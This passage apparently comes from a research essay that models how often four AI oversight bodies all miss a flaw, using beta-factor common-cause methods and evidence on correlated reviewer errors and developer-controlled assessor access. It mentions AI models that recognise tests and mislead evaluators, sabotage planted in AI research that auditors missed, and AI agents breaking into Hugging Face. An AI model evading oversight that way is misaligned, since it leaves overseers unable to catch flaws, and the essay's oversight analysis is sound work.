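Raising β from 0 to 0.1 weakens the fourth body much more in relative terms than in absolute terms. The fourth body cuts the miss probability 1.23-fold instead of 5-fold, but the reduction in percentage points only falls from 0.64 to 0.50. If 1 system in 50 has a catastrophic flaw, the fourth body prevents a missed flaw in about 1 system in 10,000, compared with 1 in 7,800 if the misses are independent. So if a fourth body was worth its cost under independence, it may well still be worth it at a β of 0.1. The change in β has a larger effect on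 the chance that all four bodies miss a flaw, which becomes 13 times as high.

At a β of 0.3, the absolute contribution also falls by more than half, to 0.26 points, so the case for a fourth body of the same kind is weaker on both measures.

### Why later bodies catch less

All the bodies in the model are equally good, but the fourth catches less because a larger share of the flaws that reach it were missed through the common cause. At a β of 0.1, that cause accounts for 10% of the flaws that the first body misses, 38% of those that the first two both miss, and 77% of those that the first three all miss. The fourth body has no chance of finding that 77%.

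As a result, the second body misses 26.5% of the flaws that the first one missed, the third misses 49% of those the first two missed, and the fourth misses 81% of those the first three missed. If the bodies missed flaws independently, each figure would be 20%.

Comparing only two bodies could therefore give false reassurance. Suppose researchers listed flaws that the developer missed and found that the evaluator missed 26.5% of them, compared with its usual 20%. They would need roughly 300 flaws to detect that difference reliably, so with a shorter list they might reasonably treat the two bodies as independent. The error for two bodies would be modest, since the product rule gives a 4% chance that both miss a flaw and the true figure is 5.31%. But if they applied the product rule to all four bodies, their estimate would be too low by a factor of 13.

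### How the floor depends on each body's miss probability

The limit of 1/β is the same for every q, but common causes matter far more when each body is good at catching flaws. The table shows the chance that all four bodies miss a flaw. The 74% is again the miss rate of the human auditors in Shenoy and colleagues' sabotage experiment.

| q | β = 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0006% | 0.50% | 1.5% |
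| 20% | 0.16% | 2.11% | 6.05% |
| 50% | 6.25% | 9.8% | 17.4% |
| 74% | 30% | 32% | 37% |

For four bodies that each miss 5% of flaws, a β of 0.1 multiplies the joint miss probability by 800. For four that each miss 74%, it raises that probability from 30% to about 32%. Four poor auditors often miss the same flaw by chance, so a common cause makes little difference. If real oversight bodies perform like the auditors in that experiment, their individual miss rates are a bigger problem than a small β, which becomes the main problem only once each body is fairly reliable.

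A common cause also makes the joint miss probability less sensitive to q. At a β of 0.1, the probability is about 20 times as high with a q of 50% as with a q of 5%, compared with 10,000 times under independence. An error in q therefore changes the probability less, but it now depends heavily on β.

### When one report is not enough

A developer that waits for two of the four bodies to report a flaw, rather than acting on the first report, has 17 times the risk of missing it if the bodies' misses are independent. At a β of 0.1, waiting for a second report only about doubles the risk, from 2.11% to 4.1%.

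The common cause contributes 2 percentage points whether the developer waits for one report or two. Rausand and Lundteigen note that the same holds for safety equipment, where the common-cause term is identical whether the system needs one working channel out of two or two out of three, because a common cause disables every channel. Requiring a second report therefore raises the risk by a smaller proportion when the bodies share a cause of failure, but it still adds 2 percentage points.

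### Bodies with different miss probabilities

The formula also works for bodies of unequal quality. In the earlier example, the developer misses 20% of flaws, the evaluator and the institute 30% each, and the regulator 50%. Suppose a common cause makes all four miss the flaw in 2% of cases. The same equation then gives independent miss probabilities of 18.4% for the developer, 28.6% each for the evaluator and the institute, and 49.0% for the regulator. The joint miss probability is the product of these four probabilities, multiplied by 98% for the cases the common cause does not affect, plus the 2% it does.

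| Bodies | Independent misses | With a 2% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 20% | 20% |
| + evaluator | 6% | 7.1% |
| + institute | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| + regulator | 0.9% | 2.7% |

The regulator, which halved the remaining risk under independence, now reduces it by about a fifth, though its contribution falls only from 0.9 to 0.75 percentage points. If we remove one body at a time, so that order doesn't matter, the miss probability is 3.5% without the regulator, 4.5% without the evaluator or without the institute, and 5.9% without the developer.

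The bodies no longer share one β. The common cause accounts for 2 of the 20 percentage points in the developer's miss probability, a β of 0.1, but for only 2 of the regulator's 50, a β of 0.04. Choosing c directly is simpler when the bodies are unequal.

The common-cause probability c cannot exceed the smallest q in the group, because a common cause makes every body miss, including the best one. If it struck in 25% of cases, the developer would miss at least 25% of flaws, which contradicts the assumption that it misses 20%. If c were 20%, the maximum, the developer would never miss a flaw for any other reason, and the other three bodies would catch nothing that it overlooked. One very good body therefore keeps the floor low, however similar the others are. If any of the four missed only 1% of flaws, a common cause could strike all four at most 1% of the time.

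Rausand and Lundteigen describe a shortcut for components with unequal failure rates, which applies a single β to the geometric mean of the rates. They warn that the result may be unrealistic unless the rates are of the same order of magnitude. In an extreme case where one body misses 1% of flaws and three others miss 50% each, the geometric mean is 18.8%, and a β of 0.1 gives a floor of 1.88%. That is impossible, because the four bodies together cannot miss more flaws than the best one misses alone.

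### Two known faults in the model

The beta-factor model assumes that a common cause disables either every body or none, but real common causes often disable only some. The NRC report notes that, in nuclear plant operating records, common causes do not always disable every redundant component. It still found the model reasonably accurate in some cases with up to three or four components, where the model overstated the risk only slightly. With more components, the model generally overstates the risk further, and the report recommends more general models.

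Four oversight bodies are at the edge of the range in which the model did well. But the NRC's experience comes from plant equipment, and a developer and a regulator probably differ more than two pumps in the same plant do. The direction of the error also depends on what β includes. If β includes every miss that a body shares with at least one other, the formula overstates the joint miss probability because it treats all of those as misses by all four. The definition used here counts only causes that affect all four bodies, so the formula treats misses from a cause that affects only three as independent and understates that probability.

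Later models, which nuclear analysts are still refining, add parameters for causes that affect only some of the components. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) examines a version that explicitly accounts for the causes of failures. Such models need more data, and AI oversight has no failure records from which to estimate even one parameter.

The other fault appears when the model is used to predict the effect of a reform. Rausand points out that if β falls while the total failure rate stays the same, independent failures must rise. Suppose the four bodies have a β of 0.3, so that 6 of each body's 20 percentage points of misses come from the common cause and 14 are independent. More varied tests then cut the common-cause part to 2 points. If q stays at 20%, the independent part has to grow from 14 points to 18, which would imply that reducing a shared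 weakness made each body worse at its own work.

The C-factor model avoids this by expressing common-cause failures as a fraction, C, of the independent failures rather than of all failures. In the example, C falls from 6/14 to 2/14, the independent part stays at 14 percentage points, and q drops from 20% to 16%.

| Bodies | Before the reform | After, with q held at 20% | After, with the C-factor model |
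|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 16% |
| 2 | 8.09% | 5.31% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 6.31% | 2.61% | 2.29% |
| 4 | 6.05% | 2.11% | 2.04% |

With four bodies, the choice of model hardly matters, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the common cause, which is 2% in both models. With one or two bodies, the beta-factor model noticeably understates the benefit of the reform. The NRC report says the two models differ only in how analysts use the data to estimate the parameter. That is true of an unchanged system, where C equals β / (1 − β) and both models give the same answer. The models give different answers when someone changes the system and has to decide what to hold constant.

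According to the NRC report that discusses operator errors, making each failure rarer and switching to another kind of system may often work better than trying to weaken the link between failures. The beta-factor formula seems to support making each failure rarer. With q at 20% and β at 0.1, halving q, each body's miss probability, lowers the joint miss probability of four bodies from 2.11% to 1.01%, while halving β lowers it to 1.13%.

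However, halving q at a fixed β assumes that the common cause also occurs half as often. Better-trained staff might make fewer independent mistakes but still miss a flaw that is hidden from everyone by the developer's documents. If the reform halves only the independent part, from 18 percentage points to 9, q falls to 11% but the common-cause probability stays at 2%. The joint miss probability is then 2.01%, almost the same as before. The C-factor model has the same weakness, because with C held constant the common-cause part shrinks whenever the independent part does. It is safer to estimate a reform's effects on common-cause misses and independent misses separately, and to calculate β afterwards if anyone needs it.

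## Which values of beta are plausible for AI oversight

Nobody has measured β for AI oversight bodies. Measuring it would require a set of known flaws that several bodies each had a chance to find, and a record of which flaws each body missed. The nearest evidence comes from machines, human reviewers, independently written software and AI systems that check other AI systems. The estimates range from 0.005 for well-designed electronics to about 0.6 for people auditing the same AI research from the same files. For four bodies as different as a developer and a regulator, values between 0.1 and 0.3 seem the most defensible, but the evidence is too indirect to rule out the rest of the range.

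### From a joint miss rate to β

Studies of reviewers seldom report β. Some report how often each reviewer misses and how often two of them miss together, and the beta-factor formula can convert those figures. Let J be the measured joint miss rate of two bodies with the same q. The formula for two bodies is

J = c + (1 − c)s², where s = (q − c) / (1 − c)

Substituting for s gives J = c + (q − c)² / (1 − c). After multiplying both sides by 1 − c, the terms in c² cancel:

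J − Jc = c − 2qc + q²

Collecting the terms in c then gives

**c = (J − q²) / (1 + J − 2q)**

and β is c / q. The numerator is the amount by which the joint miss rate exceeds the product rule. If two bodies each miss 20% of flaws and together miss 8%, c is 0.04 / 0.68, or 5.9%, and β is 0.29. If they together miss only 4%, as the product rule predicts, β is zero.

The conversion attributes all the excess overlap to a common cause, even if some of it arises because certain flaws are hard for everyone to find. It also can't show whether a cause that affected two bodies would have affected a third and a fourth. A β calculated from a pair is therefore usually an upper limit for a group of four.

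### Machines

Engineers who design electronic safety systems often have no failure records for a new design either, so they use a checklist in IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission. They score the design on factors such as the physical separation of its channels, the use of different technologies and staff training, and the score determines β. The values run from 0.5% to 5% for logic (the part that processes the signals) and from 1% to 10% for sensors. With a q of 20%, β values from 0.5% to 10% would put the joint miss probability of four bodies between 0.26% and 2.1%.

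The US nuclear industry records common-cause failures in a database that uses alpha factors, which count failure events rather than failed components. In a group of two components, α₂ is the share of failure events in which both failed from the same cause. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an α₂ of 1.07% for motor-driven pumps that fail to start. Out of 10,000 failure events, 107 would disable both pumps and 9,893 would disable one. That makes 10,107 pump failures, 214 of them from a shared cause, so β is about 0.021.

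The figure depends on why the pumps failed. The same conversion gives a β of about 0.030 for design and construction errors, 0.038 for human errors and bad procedures, and 0.067 for environmental causes such as debris or heat. An oversight body's miss is more like a design error or a bad procedure than a worn part, so 0.03 to 0.04 is probably the closer comparison. Ma and colleagues also report that, compared with the average for all components, the starting estimates are two to three times higher for strainers and 40% to 70% lower for pumps.

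These numbers take a lot of work to produce. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) describes how two analysts read each event report and decide whether the failures had a shared cause. A risk analyst then checks the results, and outside experts review them. The coding reflects how badly each component had degraded, how close together the failures came and how strong the evidence for a shared cause is. The analysts combine an industry-wide average with the records for the specific component. Analysts may still interpret the same event differently.

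When there is little data, the estimate depends mostly on the industry-wide average. Ma and Kvarfordt (2022), in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, found only five US plants with two or more turbine-driven pumps in their auxiliary feedwater systems. From 2006 to 2020 those pumps had no common-cause failures and at most one independent failure, so the estimates barely differed from the average. AI oversight has equally little data and no industry-wide average to start from.

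The nuclear figures also come from an industry that has spent decades investigating its failures. Common-cause events in the database fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020. β may not have fallen, though, because independent failures may have become rarer too. Still, plant operators have had many more chances than AI oversight bodies to find and remove shared weaknesses, so the hardware figures are best treated as what oversight might achieve after long practice.

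### Human reviewers

Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook for the NRC covers how one error changes the chance that the same person or someone else makes a related one. It distinguishes five levels of dependence, from zero to complete. At the low level, a first error raises the probability of a second by one-twentieth of the difference between its usual value and 1. The fraction is one-seventh at the moderate level and one-half at the high level.

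If q is 20%, the second reviewer's miss probability after a first miss is therefore 24%, 31% or 60%. Multiplying each by the first reviewer's 20% miss probability gives J, which the conversion formula turns into β.

| Dependence | Second misses, if the first did | Both miss (J) | β | Four miss, beta-factor model | Four miss, each depending on the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 20% | 4% | 0 | 0.16% | 0.16% |
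| Low | 24% | 4.8% | 0.06 | 1.4% | 0.28% |
| Moderate | 31% | 6.3% | 0.17 | 3.5% | 0.62% |
| High | 60% | 12% | 0.56 | 11.1% | 4.3% |
| Complete | 100% | 20% | 1 | 20% | 20% |

The last two columns start from the same pair of reviewers, but at moderate dependence the beta-factor result is more than five times the handbook result. The beta-factor model assumes that whatever links the first two reviewers links all four. Analysts who use the handbook commonly assume that each action depends only on the one immediately before it, so each reviewer's chance of missing a flaw depends only on whether the previous reviewer missed it. We can't tell from data on pairs which assumption is more accurate for four oversight bodies.

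The handbook's fractions come from expert judgement, and an analyst must also use judgement to choose a level. Herberger and Boring criticise the levels for not covering the range of dependence consistently. This is a problem for AI oversight because the true β could easily lie between 0.17, the moderate level, and 0.56, the high level. The handbook was also written for nuclear plant staff, whose tasks may be minutes apart and in the same room, whereas a developer's review and a regulator's inquiry can be a year apart.

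In a newer NRC method, analysts drop the fixed levels and examine how the first error changes the circumstances in which the next person works. For AI oversight, they would examine what a regulator does differently after an evaluator has reported no problem. If the regulator looks less hard, the evaluator's miss makes the regulator's miss more likely, and β leaves out this kind of cascade.

Shenoy and colleagues' sabotage experiment is the closest evidence on people who audit AI work. Individual auditors missed 74% of the planted problems, and 48% were missed by everyone. An average of 4.7 auditors had the chance to find each problem, and for that number the beta-factor formula gives 48% when β is about 0.6. The estimate would be 0.43 if every problem had had three auditors and 0.64 if each had had six.

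This estimate has an advantage over the others because it comes from groups of several auditors rather than pairs. But the auditors all did the same task with the same material. Four organisations with different jobs should overlap less, so 0.6 is better read as a high value than a typical one.

### Independently written software

In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers hoped to make software safer by having separate teams write the same program and comparing the outputs. They assumed that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and the researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. In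 the comparison with AI oversight, each program represents an oversight body, and each test input represents a flaw that the body may catch or miss.

Each program had to pass 200 tests before the main experiment, and six then made no errors in a million more. The average program failed on 0.07% of inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, when about 126 would be expected if failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected the independence assumption with great statistical confidence.

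Programs written at different universities still failed on the same inputs. One program from the University of Virginia failed 71 times, and on all 71 inputs two programs from the University of California, Irvine, failed as well. Knight and Leveson traced some shared failures to misunderstandings of geometry and of how computers round numbers. For example, four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment.

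In the failure counts, a program picked at random fails on 702 inputs per million, and two picked at random fail together on 13, which gives an estimated β of about 0.018.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

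Using different companies' agents helped little. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 55% of those from different agent systems failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 65% of those from the same system. Many programs, across programming languages, drew a circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them, which is sometimes a different circle.

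The reported results fit a pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs. Under this pattern, three programs voting would fail on an average of 131.0 inputs per million, and the researchers found 130.99. Two programs picked at random would fail together on about 57 inputs per million, compared with 387 for a single program. That gives a β of about 0.15, eight times the figure for the students.

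The same counts also show how often more than two programs fail together. The table gives the number of inputs per million on which every program in a randomly chosen group fails.

| Programs in the group | Written by students | Written by coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 702 | 387 |
| 2 | 13 | 57 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 20 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 6.6 |

The third and fourth programs each cut joint failures by a factor of about 12 among the students' programs and about 3 among the agents'. If the beta-factor model held exactly, four programs would fail together almost as often as two. A β calculated from groups of four would be about 0.0001 for the students and 0.017 for the agents. Shared mistakes usually affected several programs but not all, so a β estimated from pairs greatly overstates how often four programs fail together.

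This is encouraging for adding oversight bodies, but the comparison has limits. The programs had already passed an acceptance test and failed on less than 0.1% of inputs on average, while a body in the running example misses one flaw in five. Both experiments used a single programming problem. Also, 27 of the 48 agent-written programs never failed, so a random group of four often includes a flawless one, whereas no oversight body is likely to be flawless.

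Ron and colleagues also found that redundancy helped despite the shared failures. Majority votes among three programs cut the average number of failures by two-thirds. The worst group of three failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program.

### AI systems as reviewers

Oversight bodies increasingly use AI systems to test models and read transcripts, so if those systems make the same mistakes, the bodies could too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. In one dataset of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In another dataset, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models from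 different companies.

The 60% measures how often two models gave the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong, so it can't be used as a β. β depends on the joint miss rate, which is how often both are wrong in the first place. Suppose two models are each wrong 20% of the time and both wrong on exactly 4% of questions, as independence predicts. Their β would be zero even if they chose the same wrong answer every time they were both wrong. In oversight, two bodies that overlook a flaw have both missed it, whatever wrong explanation each of them gives.

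A second experiment by Kim and colleagues comes closer. They simulated a job market in which each employer used an AI model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers choosing models at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers' choices had been independent, only 0.3% would have got none. If each rejection counts as a miss, q is 75% and β is about 0.27.

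That overestimates shared error, because some applicants were presumably unsuitable and the models that rejected them were correct. Some employers also happened to use the same model. Still, the result covers 20 reviewers and shows the kind of floor that the beta-factor model predicts, where every reviewer would reject a large group of applicants even if many more reviewers were added.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. The study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Its similarity measure is zero when two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and one when they agree completely. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

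Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. An evaluator that uses one company's model to check another's may therefore be too lenient if the two models make similar mistakes. The study doesn't report a joint miss rate, so it can't be used to estimate β, but it suggests that q may fall while β rises as AI reviewers improve.

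*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports that two AI judges each missed 10.5% of dangerous cases and together missed 5.2%, which implies a β near 0.46.

### What could keep β low

The four bodies have different jobs, employ different people and answer to different authorities. A single cause can make all four miss a flaw only if it prevents both a developer's engineers with full access to the system and a regulator with legal powers from finding it.

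Two bodies with different specialisms can even miss fewer flaws together than two independent bodies would. Suppose half of all flaws concern cyberattacks and half concern biological weapons. The evaluator misses 5% of the cyber flaws and 35% of the biological ones, and the institute does the reverse. Each misses 20% overall, but together they miss 5% × 35% = 1.75%, less than half of the 4% that the product rule gives. If both specialised in cyberattacks, they would together miss 6.25%, giving a β of 0.17.

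Reliability engineers call the first case negative dependence. Rausand notes that it can occur in machines, for instance when a failed item stops vibrating and so puts less stress on its neighbour. The beta-factor model can't represent it, because c would have to be negative. But nobody systematically assigns AI oversight bodies complementary specialisms, and several of them concentrate on the same few dangers.

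Varying the methods of oversight may help more than varying the organisations. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that conventional program analysis and mathematical proof can catch types of software error that AI reviewers tend to miss together. Similarly, one oversight body might test a model's behaviour, another examine its internal workings and a third inspect the developer's records.

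### What could push β up

Rausand advises looking for shared weaknesses by checking for similarities, such as the same design, software, procedures, staff or surroundings. The four bodies have separate staff, but they examine the same model, and the three outside bodies mostly see what the developer shows them. But restricted access can't explain a miss by the developer itself, so it is more a shared weakness of the three outside bodies than of all four.

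The oversight bodies share other similarities with the developer. A model that recognises tests could mislead every body that relies on behavioural testing, and bodies that use the same public benchmarks share the gaps in those benchmarks.

The four bodies also share ideas about what to look for. The developers' safety frameworks, the government institutes and the European rules all focus on much the same dangers, and Stelling and colleagues found that most companies have made almost no commitment to look for others. All four bodies could miss a catastrophic flaw outside the familiar categories, even if each did its own work well. Similarly, the students' programs failed together because the students shared misconceptions about geometry.

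Sharing AI tools can also make oversight bodies less independent. Ghanem points out that a widely used standard for checking software defines independence as technical, managerial and financial separation from the developer. Two organisations can meet all three conditions and still license the same AI model, with the same blind spots. Adding a human reviewer won't necessarily restore independence, because a person who reads the AI's verdict first may follow it. Ghanem hypothesises that AI systems that build, defend and test software fail together, but notes that nobody has yet tested this directly across all three roles.

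### Three bands for β

The table sorts the estimates into three bands and gives the chance that four bodies with a q of 20% all miss a flaw. The last column shows how many independent bodies would do equally well.

| β | Evidence in or near the band | Joint miss probability of four bodies | Equivalent independent bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.1 | Safety electronics and nuclear pumps; low human dependence (0.06); pairs of student programs (0.018) | 0.35% to 2.1% | 3.5 to 2.4 |
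| 0.1 to 0.3 | Moderate human dependence (0.17); pairs of agent-written programs (0.15); simulated hiring (0.27) | 2.1% to 6.0% | 2.4 to 1.7 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | High human dependence (0.56); auditors of sabotaged AI research (about 0.6) | 6.0% to 12% | 1.7 to 1.3 |

The lowest band would suit bodies that choose their own tests, collect their own evidence and use different methods. Someone would also need to have looked for and removed their shared weaknesses, as nuclear engineers do. Current arrangements don't meet these conditions, because outside evaluators and institutes depend on the developer's consent and the regulator has only begun to use its powers.

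The highest band fits reviewers who do the same task with the same material. It would become more plausible for oversight if the outside bodies mainly reread the developer's test results, or if all four relied on similar AI models for testing.

The middle band seems the best working assumption for four bodies with separate staff and mandates but overlapping tests and ideas, though choosing it is a matter of judgement. Most of the estimates come from pairs and probably overstate the overlap among four bodies. That is a reason to choose a lower value, but the low hardware figures include many random breakdowns that have no counterpart in an organisation's review, so the value should be higher than those figures suggest. There is no good way to calculate how far these two errors cancel out.

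### What doubt about β does to the result

Someone who can't decide between a low and a high β can average the results for both. Suppose β is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.5. Four bodies all miss a flaw 0.35% of the time in the first case and 10.0% in the second, so the overall chance is the average, 5.2%. Using a single β in between would make the result depend heavily on the value chosen.

The arithmetic mean of 0.01 and 0.5 is 0.255, and putting that value into the formula also gives 5.2%. With four bodies, almost all of the joint miss probability comes from the floor, βq, which is proportional to β, so averaging β also averages the floor. The geometric mean, a common choice when estimates differ by a large factor, is 0.07 and would give only 1.5%, less than a third of the correct figure.

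Even a small chance of a high β can account for most of the joint miss probability. If β has a 90% chance of being 0.01 and a 10% chance of being 0.5, the joint miss probability is 1.3%, nearly four times what it would be if β were certainly 0.01. About three-quarters of it comes from the 10% chance that β is 0.5. Showing that the four bodies are reliable therefore requires an argument that a high β is very unlikely, not just that β is probably low.

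The same applies to the three bands. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives a 40% chance to a β of 0.05, 40% to 0.2 and 20% to 0.45. The average β is then 0.19 and the joint miss probability is 3.9%. Nearly half of that probability comes from the β of 0.45, even though it has only a 20% chance.

The 5.2% from the even-odds example is a reasonable figure for a decision made today, but it averages two very different cases. Among 100 systems that each have a catastrophic flaw, all four bodies would miss about 10 of the flaws in one case and, on average, fewer than one in the other. Testing could show fairly quickly which case is more likely. If researchers planted 20 flaws and at least one body caught each of them, the chance that β is 0.5 would fall from 50% to about 12%, and the joint miss probability would fall from 5.2% to 1.5%. The bodies' own findings could not replace this test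 because they leave out any flaw that all four missed.

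## Shared causes that reach some bodies and not others

The beta-factor model leaves out *partial common causes*, which affect some of the bodies but not others. If a developer keeps certain records from outsiders, the evaluator, the institute and the regulator may all miss a flaw that the records would reveal, while the developer's own staff can still find it. Rausand likewise distinguishes complete failures of a group of machines from partial ones, in which more than one but not all fail.

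A single β can't describe such a cause, because the overlap differs between pairs. A restriction on outside access adds nothing to the overlap between the developer and the evaluator, but it could explain much of the overlap between the evaluator and the institute. An analyst who measured β on two outside bodies would therefore overestimate how often all four miss a flaw, while one who measured it on the developer and the evaluator would underestimate it.

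### Models that allow partial causes

The *multiple Greek letter model* splits β into stages. In a group of four components, β becomes the share of a component's failures whose cause also reaches at least one other component. γ is the share of those shared failures that reach at least two others, and δ is the share of these that reach all three. In the *alpha-factor model*, used for the nuclear failure records, α₁ is the share of failure events in a group of four that disable one component, α₂ is the share that disable two, and so on up to α₄.

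Both models can include a cause that disables three of four components. In their usual form, however, they assume symmetry, which Rausand defines as every combination of the same number of components being equally likely to fail. Under that assumption, a cause that disables three of four oversight bodies is as likely to spare the regulator as the developer, whereas a restriction on outside access always spares the developer.

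*An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) deals with this problem in software for nuclear plants. In its example, components A, B and C all follow the same procedures, but only A and B are in the same place, so A and B belong to two groups. Applying the alpha-factor model to each group may give two different probabilities for a joint failure of A and B, and a computer program may count the same failure twice. Putting all three components in one large group avoids the double counting but ignores the shared location.

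The modified beta-factor method, which Kančev and Čepin proposed in 2012, gives each group its own beta, the share of a component's failures that come from that group's shared cause. A component's total beta is the sum of the betas of the groups it belongs to, and the rest of its failures are independent. Each group has only one shared event, the failure of all its members, so no failure is counted twice. An evaluator could belong to one group with all the other bodies, a second with the outside bodies, and a third with the bodies that use the same AI model to read transcripts.

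The method assumes that all components have the same total failure probability, which holds in the running example but probably not in reality. The betas can also add up to more than 1, which would mean that a body has more shared misses than total misses. Analysts then have to scale the betas down.

Shorthill and colleagues had little failure data, so they chose each β using a checklist of eight factors, including diversity, testing and safety culture. In the hardware version, the worst score on every factor gives a β of 0.3. They let β range from 0.001 to 0.999 in the software version, because redundant components often run identical code and so contain identical defects. Oversight bodies that delegated their work to the same AI model would similarly share its defects.

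They also warn about an older checklist in which the analyst scores 19 defences from 0 (strong) to 1 (useless) and multiplies the scores to get β. If 18 defences score 0.99 and one scores 0.1, β is 0.083, although nearly all the defences are worthless. An oversight checklist built this way could make four similar bodies look diverse because of one difference between them.

### What OpenAI lets outside assessors see

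Dependence on developers for access to frontier models is the clearest documented example of a cause that only outside bodies share. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, OpenAI said it had worked with the US and UK institutes and with three private testers, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It gave outside assessors early and final versions of its o3 model, so they all depended on the same company for what they tested. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied the model, its raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve METR's post about the results.

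Under the November 2026 agreements described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will see far more than earlier evaluators did, but OpenAI still decides most of what they see.

OpenAI gives Transluce, METR and Apollo Research access to its models on different terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access, starting in early December, to "a handful" of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. METR will study a single reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within it, according to OpenAI's terms as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a team of six for four months. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess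 AI safety*, citing TechCrunch, reports that the team's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods.

OpenAI also controls access to documents. Transluce may read selected alignment tests, many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its systems are safe. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to agree. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but UA.News reports that it has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable.

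The rules on staff are tighter. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI also approves the members of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

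Some of the restrictions concern publication, which affects what happens after a catch. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. But an unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a catastrophic flaw that Transluce found would count as a catch even if only the committee heard about it. Limits on Transluce's access to models, documents and staff, however, can cause a miss.

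OpenAI presents the agreements as a large increase in access, meant to help assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated" (quoted in ITPro). The company told Boise State Public Radio that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list. A developer also has ordinary reasons for caution, since details of how it builds its models would be valuable to competitors and attackers.

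Critics compare the terms with the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators in September 2026. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors have very narrow remits, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. She argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, wrote that the company was quietly walking back an "awkward overpromise".

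Mother Jones objects that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what assessors examine. It also points to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment will cover less than METR proposed in October. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary programme but agrees that it falls short of Altman's pledge. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

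Under these terms, one company's decision can limit several outside bodies at once. The terms don't show that any of them has missed a flaw as a result, or how often that would happen. The four assessors also have different tasks, so OpenAI might withhold a record from one and show it to another.

Some evidence suggests that limited access causes misses. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the behaviour behind the incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo performs embedded evaluations, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the point about timing is sound, because a test of the final version comes too late to prevent harm done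 by an earlier one. Similarly, in Marks and colleagues' hidden-objective experiment, the team that failed was the one without the training data.

### Shared tools and shared contractors

Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face incident. They had six days on site over three visits. Mother Jones reports that there was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described in their report as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details.

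AI review tools are another potential common cause. Since AI reviewers tend to make the same errors, two bodies that delegate their reading to similar models could overlook the same passage in the same transcript, while a body whose staff read it themselves might notice it. This cause would divide the bodies differently than access does, because it would affect a developer that also used AI agents to analyse its transcripts but not a regulator that didn't use them.

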